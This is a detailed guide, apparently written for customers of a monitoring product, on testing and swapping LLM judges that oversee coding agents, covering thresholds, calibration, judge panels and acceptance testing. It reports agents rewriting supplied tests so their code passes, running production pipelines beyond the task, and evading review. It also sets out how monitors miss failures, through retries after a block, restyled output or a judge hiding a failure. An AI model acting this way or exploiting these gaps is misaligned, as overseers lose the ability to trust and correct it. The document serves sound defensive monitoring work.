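| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6 | 0 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 initially had false-positive rates of 42% and 58%, too high for either to be usable, but both rates fell to almost zero after the author corrected the labels. The author read the models' explanations and found that both had flagged the agent for rewriting broken tests supplied with the tasks so that its code would pass. The author had not thought of this as a failure when labelling the runs.

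A customer who looked only at the original false-alarm rates would have rejected two of the more observant judges. Reading a sample of the explanations before counting false alarms avoids this mistake, and a dozen explanations take little time to read.

The table includes too few runs to rank the models. One clean run accounts for 8 percentage points, and DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and DeepSeek V3, which does not, differ by a single case. Still, the newer Qwen3.6 27B caught three of four backdoors (secret ways into a program), while Llama 3.3 70B, more than twice its size, caught none. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to a judge's ability when the candidates come from different generations.

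### What AI companies use on their own agents

AI developers face the same trade-off, with far more traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that checking everything with the most capable monitors is very costly, so developers often use cheaper monitors broadly and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. The paper also warns that the sorting step may send risky activity to a weak monitor by mistake. Watcher customers take the same risk with triage.

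Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. According to Diario TI's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report, these monitors review transcripts of internal use after the event, and for part of the traffic Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of that month, says the company has extended this kind of review to most other internal use of its advanced agents. Weaker monitors make such broad coverage cheaper.

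In the spring, OpenAI relied on a strong reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read its coding agents' sessions. It has since built a system with several stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

Activation probes are small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the agent's internal activity. They avoid part of the capability gap because they don't rely on interpreting the agent's work from the outside. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms, and also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the model-based reviewer. Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs go directly to that reviewer.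 A customer whose agent runs on a closed model cannot use probes, because probes need access to the model's internals.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes a reviewer that sees the same context the monitored agent had when it acted. If it finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. Running code is another way to narrow a capability gap, because a judge that cannot predict what a database script will do could run it on a copy of the database and see which columns disappear.

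Outside reviewers have tested parts of both companies' monitoring and found specific weaknesses, so a customer cannot assume that either company's kind of judge is good enough and simply adopt it. Both companies also have staff to investigate alerts, which a small engineering team may lack.

### When the permitted judge is small or old

Some customers have little choice of judge. A bank that must keep transcripts in its own data centre may be able to run only a modest open model, and a government office may have approved one model two years ago and none since. These customers should check exactly what restricts them. If the limit is hardware, a newer model of the same size may be a much better judge. If the limit is an old approval, the results from METR's grid support renewing the approval whenever the agent changes.

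The customer can also narrow the gap by using a less capable agent. If the bank's judge cannot follow what the newest coding agent does to a payments database, the bank can use that agent only for less sensitive projects and give the database work to an older one. The older agent may make more mistakes, but the judge is more likely to understand them.

If the judge is still weak, the customer should rely little on its approval, because nobody checks the actions it passes. Its alarms are more useful, since a person can check them and dismiss the false ones. Fixed rules can block actions the customer never wants, and a person can approve those the judge cannot assess, such as changes to the structure of a live database. The judge can then handle narrow questions about the rest.

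OpenAI's random sample is one way to check whether a judge that raises no alarm is missing harmful actions. On Apollo Research's traffic, triage alone approves about 3,900 of every 10,000 actions. A 5% sample of those is 195 actions, which a stronger model or a person could review. If four of the 3,900 were harmful, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Over ten such batches, with 40 harmful actions in total, the chance is about 87%. The sample therefore does little to stop any particular failure, but over time it would probably reveal that the judge is missing some.

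The customer also has to decide what happens when a session is too long for the judge's context window, which is more likely with an old model. The software can split the transcript into pieces and score each one, attaching the user's original request to every piece so the judge can tell what the user authorised. The judge may still miss a failure spread thinly over several pieces. If the software can't split the transcript, it should treat the session as unreviewed and send it to a person.

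## What changes when one judge model is swapped for another

A customer who replaces a judge with an equally capable one can still get different decisions, because capable models often detect the same problem in a session but score it differently.

### Sixteen judges on one scale

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges of 2,904 coding sessions. The sessions came from the company's own staff and from a public collection called SWE-chat. A language model edited a failure of a chosen type and severity into each one, and a filter discarded the implausible results. There were five types of failure:

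- exposed passwords and keys
- exposed personal data
- ignored instructions
- deletions that the user had not authorised
- other security flaws and actions beyond the agent's authority, the broadest type

Each judge read the whole session with a rubric for one type of failure and gave a score from 1 to 10. It was not told what the editing model had inserted or how severe the failure was meant to be. The reference severities came from a longer process in which several models were told about the inserted failure, gave scores, and corrected one another, so the study measures the judges' agreement with that process.

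Apollo Research used two measures to compare the judge's scores with the reference severities. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rank the sessions in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n sessions without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a session's two ranks. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between score and reference, (1/n)Σ|score − reference|. Good ranking matters when a reviewer only has time for the 50 worst sessions, and low error matters when a monitor sends every session scored 8 or higher to a person.

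Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, 0.90 points. A single judge's error could differ by up to 0.9 points between types of failure, and most judges scored ignored instructions least accurately. A customer mainly concerned about one type of failure should compare judges on that type.

The study's results apply better to trailing review than to blocking, because the judges wrote long explanations before scoring. Even Opus 4.7, one of the two fastest strong judges, took about 20 seconds per session.

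### Two cases at a threshold of 6

Apollo Research describes two sessions on which the judges disagreed. In one, a developer asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran the full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse (reference severity 8). In the other, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design (reference severity 2).

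The table uses a threshold of 6, which is Watcher's default. The last column gives the thresholds that would flag the production run but not the token.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) | Thresholds that get both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, missed | 2, passed | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5, missed | 3, passed | 4 or 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6, flagged | 1, passed | 2 to 6 |
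| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7, flagged | 1, passed | 2 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7, flagged | 5, passed | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7, flagged | 7, false alarm | none |

If a customer replaced Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 and left the rubric and the threshold of 6 unchanged, the monitor would start catching the production run but would also raise a false alarm about the token. With Opus 4.8, the customer could get both cases right by lowering the threshold to 5, but no threshold works for GPT-5.5 because it gave both cases a 7.

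The judges' explanations show why they differed. Opus 4.8 called the production run a material failure but gave the agent credit because the company could recover from it. GPT-5.5 acknowledged that the token gave little access but still treated committing it as serious. Apollo Research found the same tendencies more widely. Claude judges often identified a violation and then discounted it, especially when the work looked local or internal, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least.

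Two cases are too few to choose a judge by. Gemini 2.5 Pro does best in the table, but other models beat it across the full set, so Apollo Research advises against using it alone. GPT-5.5's scores were on average at or below the reference, so it is not generally too severe.

### Why the threshold has to change with the judge

The meaning of a threshold of 6 depends on the judge that produces the scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes each judge's trade-off between missed failures and false alarms as a curve. Comparing two judges at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on different curves, so the result is weak evidence about which judge is better.

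Two judge models can be equally good at ranking sessions and still score them differently. In Apollo Research's later study, *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked sessions with ignored instructions about equally well, with correlations of 0.816 and 0.818. But Sonnet's scores were off by 1.39 points on average, and GPT-5.4's by 0.79. A customer who picked the worst 50 sessions for review could therefore use either model, but one who blocked sessions at a score of 6 would get different results depending on the model.

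The best alert threshold can vary widely between judge models, as a monitor at the American retailer Target shows. It scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert when the score is low. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, compared the judges with human labels to find the threshold for each that best balanced missed failures against false alarms. It was 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 for OpenAI's o3 and 5 for Mixtral, an older open model. Judging product recommendations is unlike judging a force-push, but the thresholds differ for the same reason, which is that models use a ten-point scale differently.

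Some swaps matter much less. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B score 140 responses for harm. The two models gave the same score 63% of the time and were within a point of each other 97.8% of the time. When the researchers reduced the scores to a yes or no, they agreed on 94.9% of the responses. If two judges are this close, a swap mainly affects cases near the threshold.

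To reset a threshold, the customer can fix the false-positive rate, as METR did for its grid of judges and agents. Suppose the customer accepts alarms on 2% of harmless actions. It scores a set of known harmless actions with the new judge, finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 2% of them, and then measures recall at that threshold on known failures. This method requires a score. If a judge returns only "allow" or "block", *A Judge Should Know What Changed* recommends asking it for a graded score and applying the threshold outside the model.

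Alarm rates on a dashboard also need to be read differently after a swap. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases a judge will flag when the true failure rate is α:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose a company wants no more than 5% of its sessions to contain a failure. At that limit, a judge with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate will flag 6.4% of sessions, and one with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate will flag 13%. If 10% of sessions are flagged, that implies about 9% contain a failure if the company uses the first judge, and none do if it uses the second.

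### When a new threshold is not enough

Swaps also happen within a model family, when a provider releases a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals and found three kinds of change.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the difference was a general shift in its scores. A new threshold can correct much of such a shift, although some proposals still change rank.

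Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant would make some of its scores worse. When a new judge ranks the cases differently, no threshold can restore the old decisions, so the customer has to rescore the cases or keep the old judge.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading them might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. The same version distinguished good code from bad normally. A judge that works on one kind of task may therefore fail on another.

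GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, as it was with the website token. The two versions put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores using a small set of reference proposals reduced this to 19%.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on cases that cover the whole range of quality. If more than half the scores are identical, or good and bad cases get nearly the same scores, the customer does not use the new judge. Otherwise, the customer checks whether the ranking of cases has changed more than it does when one judge scores everything twice. If not, but more than 10% of cases have crossed the threshold, adjusting the scores is enough. The researchers set these limits after seeing part of their data and have not tried the procedure on a real swap between developers. They found such swaps at least as disruptive as a new version.

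Subtracting a lenient judge's average excess over human scores sometimes works well as a correction. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, lenient judges scored the models' answers 6 to 18 points higher than human graders did, and more answers reached the pass mark of 50. The correction largely restored the pass rates, because the judges agreed on which systems were better.

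### Instructions tuned to another model

A prompt can also favour the judge it was written for. Target's engineers changed o3's instructions to make its answers easier for software to read and to reduce the number of alerts. With the new instructions, o3's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.829. When Nesen and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5, its AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, which is barely better than guessing and could not have been fixed by a new threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.856 to 0.668.

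A vendor has probably refined its prompt on its default judge, so customers who replace that judge risk using a prompt that doesn't suit the new one. If the new judge does badly, the prompt may be the cause, and Watcher customers cannot rewrite the prompts for the live judges.

Apollo Research studied which parts of a monitor's prompt matter when it judges coding agents. It removed or shortened parts of a prompt of about 281 lines and had Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 1,094 sessions with each version. Differences below about 0.04 points of error or 0.05 of rank correlation could be due to chance.

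| Part removed | Change in average error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write out the reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Without the rubric, the judges still ranked the sessions in nearly the same order but scored them less accurately. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the reference severities came from the same rubric. Still, the result suggests that a customer whose custom grader has a vague scale could get a sensible ranking but scores that don't suit any threshold chosen in advance.

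The figures in the table are averages over the three models, but the results differ by model where the company reports them separately. With the models' built-in reasoning off, removing the whole step-by-step procedure raised GPT-5.4's error by 0.39 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.25. With built-in reasoning on its high setting, Gemini's error rose more, by 0.11 compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.4. A customer who shortens a prompt to save money should therefore test it with the judge that will use it. Condensing the text is safer than deleting sections. A version 45% as long raised the average error by 0.044, while deleting sections to reach a similar length raised it by 0.16 to 0.19.

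In the 16-judge study, turning on built-in reasoning raised the rank correlation of small judges by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference for the strongest ones. A customer who switches from Opus 4.8 to a small model and leaves reasoning off could therefore lose more accuracy than necessary.

### What averaging several judges can remove

A customer can also use several judges and average their scores. In the two cases above, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 average 6 for the production run and 5 for the token. At a threshold of 6, the pair gets both cases right, although each model alone gets one wrong.

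How much averaging helps depends on how similar the judges' errors are. Let each judge's error be its score minus the reference, let σ² be the variance of those errors, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of k judges contains k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each divided by k²:

Variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

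The table shows how much of one judge's variance remains.

| Correlation ρ | Three judges | Ten judges | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.56 | 71% | 60% | 56% |
| 0.78 | 85% | 80% | 78% |

Apollo Research found the highest correlation between judges' errors, 0.78, in a pair of Claude models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.76, and the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Averaging three judges as closely correlated as the Claude pair would leave 85% of a single judge's error variance, so a customer would pay for three checks and gain little. Wrong reference severities would inflate these correlations somewhat, as wrong answer keys can in multiple-choice tests.

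Errors by judges from different developers can have a correlation well above 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 among ten judges built on smaller open models, but an average of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On one collection, those three chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they were often wrong on the same pairs. In the same collection, errors by leading models from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as errors by three Gemini models (0.40). Model family mattered more in Apollo Research's study, which may be because it measured errors in severity scores rather than in choices between two answers.

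The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If three judges all tend to score a point too low, their average will also be a point too low. Averaging corrects a bias only when the judges lean in different directions, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on the production run and the token.

This also explains why asking one model several times helps less than asking different models. Repeated calls average out the random variation in a model's answers but don't change its usual leniency or severity. Apollo Research found that repeated calls barely reduced most judges' error. Even for small models, which vary more, making the second call to a different model almost always worked better.

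The best panels in the study all combined models from different developers. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The lowest error fell from 0.90 points with GPT-5.5 alone to 0.85 with the pair and 0.82 with the best three. Apollo Research says these gains are upper limits because it picked the best panels and scored them on the same sessions. Sixteen judges can form 560 groups of three, and the best group's score will be partly due to luck, so customers should expect smaller gains on new sessions.

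### The case for one good judge

Mixing models may add little if the customer is confident that none of the judges is deliberately hiding failures. In that case, the quality of the model may matter more than variety, and the money for extra calls may be better spent on the strongest judge or on more varied examples to train a single monitor. Teams in machine-learning competitions gain from combining models, but the gains are usually modest and the combined systems expensive to run.

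In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families decided by majority vote whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors were so alike that they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, weaker judges outvoted the best one, so the panel was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for its best member.

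A customer has to know which judge is best before relying on it alone, and Kohli identified the best member from the answers. Averaging severity scores preserves more information than voting, since a judge that gives a 10 counts for more than one that gives a 6. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding mediocre judges than against Apollo Research's pairs of strong ones.

The cost is easier to compare. These are the July prices of Apollo Research's recommended judges and panels, with the bill for 10,000 sessions.

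| Judge or panel | Per session | 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 | $400 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 | $440 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, built-in reasoning off | $0.19 | $1,900 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 | $3,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 | $4,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 | $8,900 |

The most expensive panel costs more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone and improves rank correlation by at most 0.02. The cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, is better value because adding Nano raises the price of Flash by only 10%. Apollo Research advises against using Nano as the only judge but found that two cheap models together often beat one call to an expensive model.

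A customer could also use a second judge only for sessions that the first scores near the threshold. This would have helped with the production run if Opus 4.8 had been the first judge, since it scored the session 5. If Sonnet 4.6 had been first, the session would not have reached the second judge, because Sonnet scored it 2.

Customers who don't fully trust a judge have a stronger reason to add one from another developer, but they should not average the two scores. If one judge gives a password theft a 9 and the other gives it a 1 to hide the failure, the average is 5 and the action runs. Acting on the higher score prevents this, but it also means acting on every false alarm that either judge raises, including GPT-5.5's alarm about the token.

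### Judges of regulatory compliance

Disagreement between judges is particularly awkward when a company uses them to check whether an AI system's answers comply with the law. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested this with GovLLM, an open-source monitor that runs entirely on the customer's own hardware. For 49 cases, four small judges answered yes-or-no questions about privacy, transparency, human oversight, manipulation and resistance to planted instructions. One question was whether an answer on a medical, legal or financial matter encouraged the user to consult a professional.

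The judges agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Which judge did better depended on the question. Microsoft's phi4-mini matched the reference on 81.5% of the questions about planted instructions, and Alibaba's qwen3:1.7b matched it on 37.1%. On transparency, qwen3 did better, with 66.7% against 50.0%. In a separate set of prompts, phi4-mini scored one answer 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 and qwen3 scored the same answer 1.0, so any threshold above 0 would have produced opposite verdicts.

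Changes to the prompt also affected the judges differently. Rearranging the questions cut phi4-mini's agreement on privacy by 25 percentage points but left Mistral 7B's unchanged. Adding five marked examples per topic raised Gemma's overall agreement by 11.8 points, while qwen3 gained on some topics and lost as much on others.

Giving all four judges equal weight produced 61.8% agreement, worse than phi4-mini alone. Assigning each topic to the judge that did best on it produced 72.6%, 3.5 points more than phi4-mini. The OECD catalogue entry *GovLLM* reports a gain of 10.9 points over the best single judge, but that is actually the gain over the average of the four. Even the 3.5-point gain may be luck, because Dussert assigned the topics and measured the result on the same cases. With only about ten cases per topic, the figures for each topic could be off by 15 to 30 points.

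Other tests have found much better agreement. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which covers questions about the EU AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the judge model in all 50 sampled cases. The judge's verdicts on two of those cases varied across three runs, so a different run could have lowered agreement to 48 out of 50.

How much results change with the judge seems to depend partly on the kind of question. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judges assess reasoning about human-rights cases. Each judge agreed with human annotators at least 96% of the time on whether a required step was present. When scoring conciseness from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.54 points stricter than the annotators, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.44 points more lenient, and GPT-5.5 almost exactly matched them. Swapping judges may therefore change compliance scores less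 when the rubric covers whether a warning is present than when it covers how adequate the warning is.

Judges that agree on overall rankings may still misjudge individual answers. Four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test based on the work of magistrates, ranked the competing models in almost the same order. Each model's rank depends on many answers, so individual misjudgements can cancel out, but a compliance officer has to decide about one answer at a time. Rankings can also change with the judge. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants anticipate users' needs, GPT-5.5 came first with a GPT-5.4 judge, while a Qwen model came first with judges from Anthropic and Moonshot AI.

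Dussert proposes sending cases to a person when the judges disagree, because the law may be unclear in those cases. This is a sensible use of a panel, but the person also needs a sample of the cases on which the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. A reviewer who read only the disagreements would have missed all of these unanimous errors.

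## Testing a monitor whose model the customer chose

A customer who replaces a monitor's judge model is running a monitor that nobody has tested. Measuring how well it works takes a few hundred labelled cases from the customer's own agents and a calculation of how much can be concluded from them.

### What a vendor's accuracy figure describes

Watcher's 92.9% recall applies only to the combination of models, rubric, thresholds and test cases that Apollo Research used, and it may be slightly too high even for that combination. The company says it adjusted the context, models and thresholds to get the best results on its evaluations, and it doesn't mention holding out any cases for a final measurement. A threshold chosen because it did well on one set of cases usually does a little worse on new ones.

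The monitored model matters too. Watcher's default gateway is a Claude model, so a company that uses Claude Code would want to know whether recall is lower for Claude Code than for Codex. Apollo Research breaks down its written results by severity and configuration, but not by agent family.

Apollo Research built the test from its own staff's sessions and the public collection SWE-chat. The AI research lab Transluce also used SWE-chat in its study of real sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Every model the study lists for SWE-chat is a Claude model, and Opus 4.6 accounts for almost 80% of the sessions. Apollo Research may have drawn a different sample, but its figure probably describes Claude agents better than GPT agents. Even a breakdown by agent wouldn't settle whether a Claude judge is lenient toward Claude's actions, because an editing model inserted the failures.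 The dangerous command in a Claude session might have come from another model.

A monitor's error rates can change with the monitored model simply because models write differently. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models trained to recognise harmful answers. Another model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, in different styles. A person then relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

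| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Missed when retold as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Of the 50 harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more than before and WildGuard missed five more. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly flagged 18% of the safe stories, up from 12%. Rewriting the answers as bullet points hardly changed the miss rates. A customer could see a similar rise in errors after replacing an agent that writes terse notes with one that explains its commands at length.

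*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges, two of them the same, on the answers of four open models under attack. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and balanced the main comparison so that guessing would be right half the time. When they put harmful requests directly to the models, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the topic and the method of attack. Moving the threshold didn't help much, because the judges ranked the answers poorly. For one judge, AUROC on the Llama answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

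These figures exaggerate how bad the judges would be on ordinary traffic. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already called harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The judges were also small specialist models, older than those a customer would now consider. But the result shows that a judge's accuracy on one model's output can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another's.

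### An acceptance test

Suppose a payments company runs both Claude Code and Codex and wants to replace Watcher's gateway with an open model on its own servers. It could test the replacement in six steps.

1. Collect local cases. The company runs the monitor in observe mode for a few weeks and draws 1,000 harmless actions at random from real sessions. It adds harmless actions that look alarming, such as a force-push the developer had asked for. It then gathers 200 failures, using its incident records first and inserting failures into its own sessions to make up the number. Half the cases come from each agent.
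2. Have people label them. Two engineers score each case without seeing the judge's score or each other's, then discuss their disagreements. Cases they can't agree on go into a separate group, since no judge can be right or wrong about them.
3. Split the cases in two. Everything from one developer or project goes into the same half. Otherwise the company would choose the threshold and test it on near-copies of the same cases.
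4. Set each judge's threshold on the first half, allowing every judge the same false-positive rate, such as 2%.
5. Fix the model version, rubric and threshold, then run the second half once. Each judge scores each agent's actions. If a judge refuses or returns no score, the company records whatever its failure setting would have done.
6. Send some failures through the complete monitor in a sandbox and check that the actions really stop.

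The labellers need checking as well. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten answers. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They also found that sending harmful material to commercial models for judging often got accounts suspended. A customer should get the provider's approval before testing, because a suspension could also disable the live monitor.

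Step 3 keeps each developer's sessions in the same half because failures cluster. In Transluce's study, one SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases in which an agent evaded review, almost half the total. If those sessions were split across both halves, a judge could do well just by suiting that person's project.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show the need for the last step most clearly in *Catching One in Five*, where they tested their own company's food-ordering agent in simulated conversations. In one batch of 100, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate flagged none. The judge had detected many such problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described faults in order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But the rubric had categories only for intent, personalisation and brand voice, so the judge filed 113 of the 114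 under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed check, so a better judge model would not have changed its results.

### What 46 catches out of 50 can prove

The table shows invented results from the second half of the payments company's cases, with 50 failures by each agent.

| Judge | Claude Code's failures caught | 95% interval | Codex's failures caught | 95% interval |
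|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default gateway | 41 of 50 | 69–90% | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| Replacement | 45 of 50 | 79–96% | 43 of 50 | 74–93% |

The grid suggests that the default judge is weaker on Claude Code, though 50 cases per cell may be too few to tell. A single total for each judge would hide any such difference, because the judges caught 87 and 88 failures across both agents.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If a judge catches a share p of n failures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

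(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the judge catches 46 of 50 failures, p is 0.92 and the limits are 0.81 and 0.97. The judge could therefore miss as few as one failure in 30 or as many as one in five. Catching 460 of 500 would narrow the limits to 0.89 and 0.94.

Because both judges scored the same failures, the company can compare them more precisely by applying McNemar's test to the scores it already has. The test uses only the cases on which the judges differed. Suppose the replacement caught six of Claude Code's failures that the default missed, and the default caught two that the replacement missed. If the judges were equally good, either would be equally likely to have caught each of these eight failures, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. With four times as many failures and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8,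 and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that a judge never raises false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports that one judge raised none on 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate still reached 3.6%. When a test produces no false alarms, the upper limit is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,700 harmless actions without an alarm, far more than the payments company's 500.

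### Labels written by other models

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is expensive, so vendors use models for most of it. When Apollo Research looked for models to label Watcher's test cases, it found that models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol best matched its human labels. Watcher's launch defaults, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are closely related to those two models.

A judge related to the labelling model can score well by sharing its mistakes. If a test has 100 real failures and the labelling model wrongly marks ten as harmless, a judge that also marks those ten as harmless is scored as correct on them.

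| | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 90 correctly labelled failures | 86 | 84 |
| Caught, of the 10 labelled harmless | 2 | 8 |
| Recall according to the labels | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Real recall | 88% | 92% |
| Correct alarms counted as false | 2 | 8 |

The unrelated judge is better, but the test gives it lower recall and counts more false alarms against it. This matters particularly to BYOM customers, who often choose a judge because it comes from another developer.

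Apollo Research acknowledges the circularity in its comparison of 16 judges. It says it refined the labelling process until the labels matched its own view in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. That check should catch obvious errors, but someone who sees a finished label and a plausible explanation may accept a score they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Two related models can also agree more closely with each other than with a more careful process. In the same study, the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.93 with each other, while no judge's scores correlated above 0.90 with the reference.

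A customer can still have a model draft the labels. People should then label a random sample without seeing the draft. The sample should include cases where all the models agree, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. If the draft labels are often wrong on one type of failure, people need to label every case of that type.

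### Fixed examples and live use

Scoring the same stored set of actions with every judge makes comparisons fair, but it can hide problems that appear only in use. Khullar and colleagues warn that a model can look reliable on fixed examples and still be too lenient toward an action it has just produced, which could lead a developer to set the wrong threshold.

The acceptance test therefore needs a live part. In a disposable copy of a project, the company gives each agent tasks that include vague requests and tempting shortcuts, such as the instruction "clean up old branches" in a cluttered repository. The monitor scores the actions the agent proposes, using the same software and message format as in production. If the judge and the agent are the same model, the company can compare these live scores with scores for the same actions shown in new conversations. A consistent gap suggests that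 the monitor presents the agent's actions to the judge as if the judge had taken them.

Live tests also show what happens after a block, which stored cases can't show because each ends with the verdict on a single action. A working agent may reword the command and try again. If a judge catches 93% of dangerous actions and its misses on each attempt are independent, an agent that makes five attempts has a 30% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.93⁵). The real figure should be lower where the judge recognises the same danger in every version, and could be higher if the agent learns from the reasons for each refusal.

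A few days of live tests may not produce enough agent failures to measure recall precisely. The stored cases are better for that, while the live runs are better for finding faults in the set-up.

### Failures that somebody inserted

Most recall figures for monitors come from inserted failures, because natural ones are scarce. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to label about 50,000 actions to find 50. Insertion also lets the tester choose the type and severity of each failure. Apollo Research argues that inserting failures into real sessions is more realistic than inserting them into the simpler artificial environments common in research, since real sessions offer more ways to do harm.

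But an inserted failure can be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled refunds correctly, then altered one step at a time. In some altered runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but told the customer the right one. A judge reading the whole run could notice the mismatch without checking the refund rules. When a real agent worked at the same desk, all 20 of its refund messages matched the amount it had refunded, so this clue would be missing in practice.

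The wording of an inserted failure can matter as much. In another set of runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's message. The best judge flagged one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 runs, so its 18% recall on this fault depended largely on which promises Mohammadi wrote.

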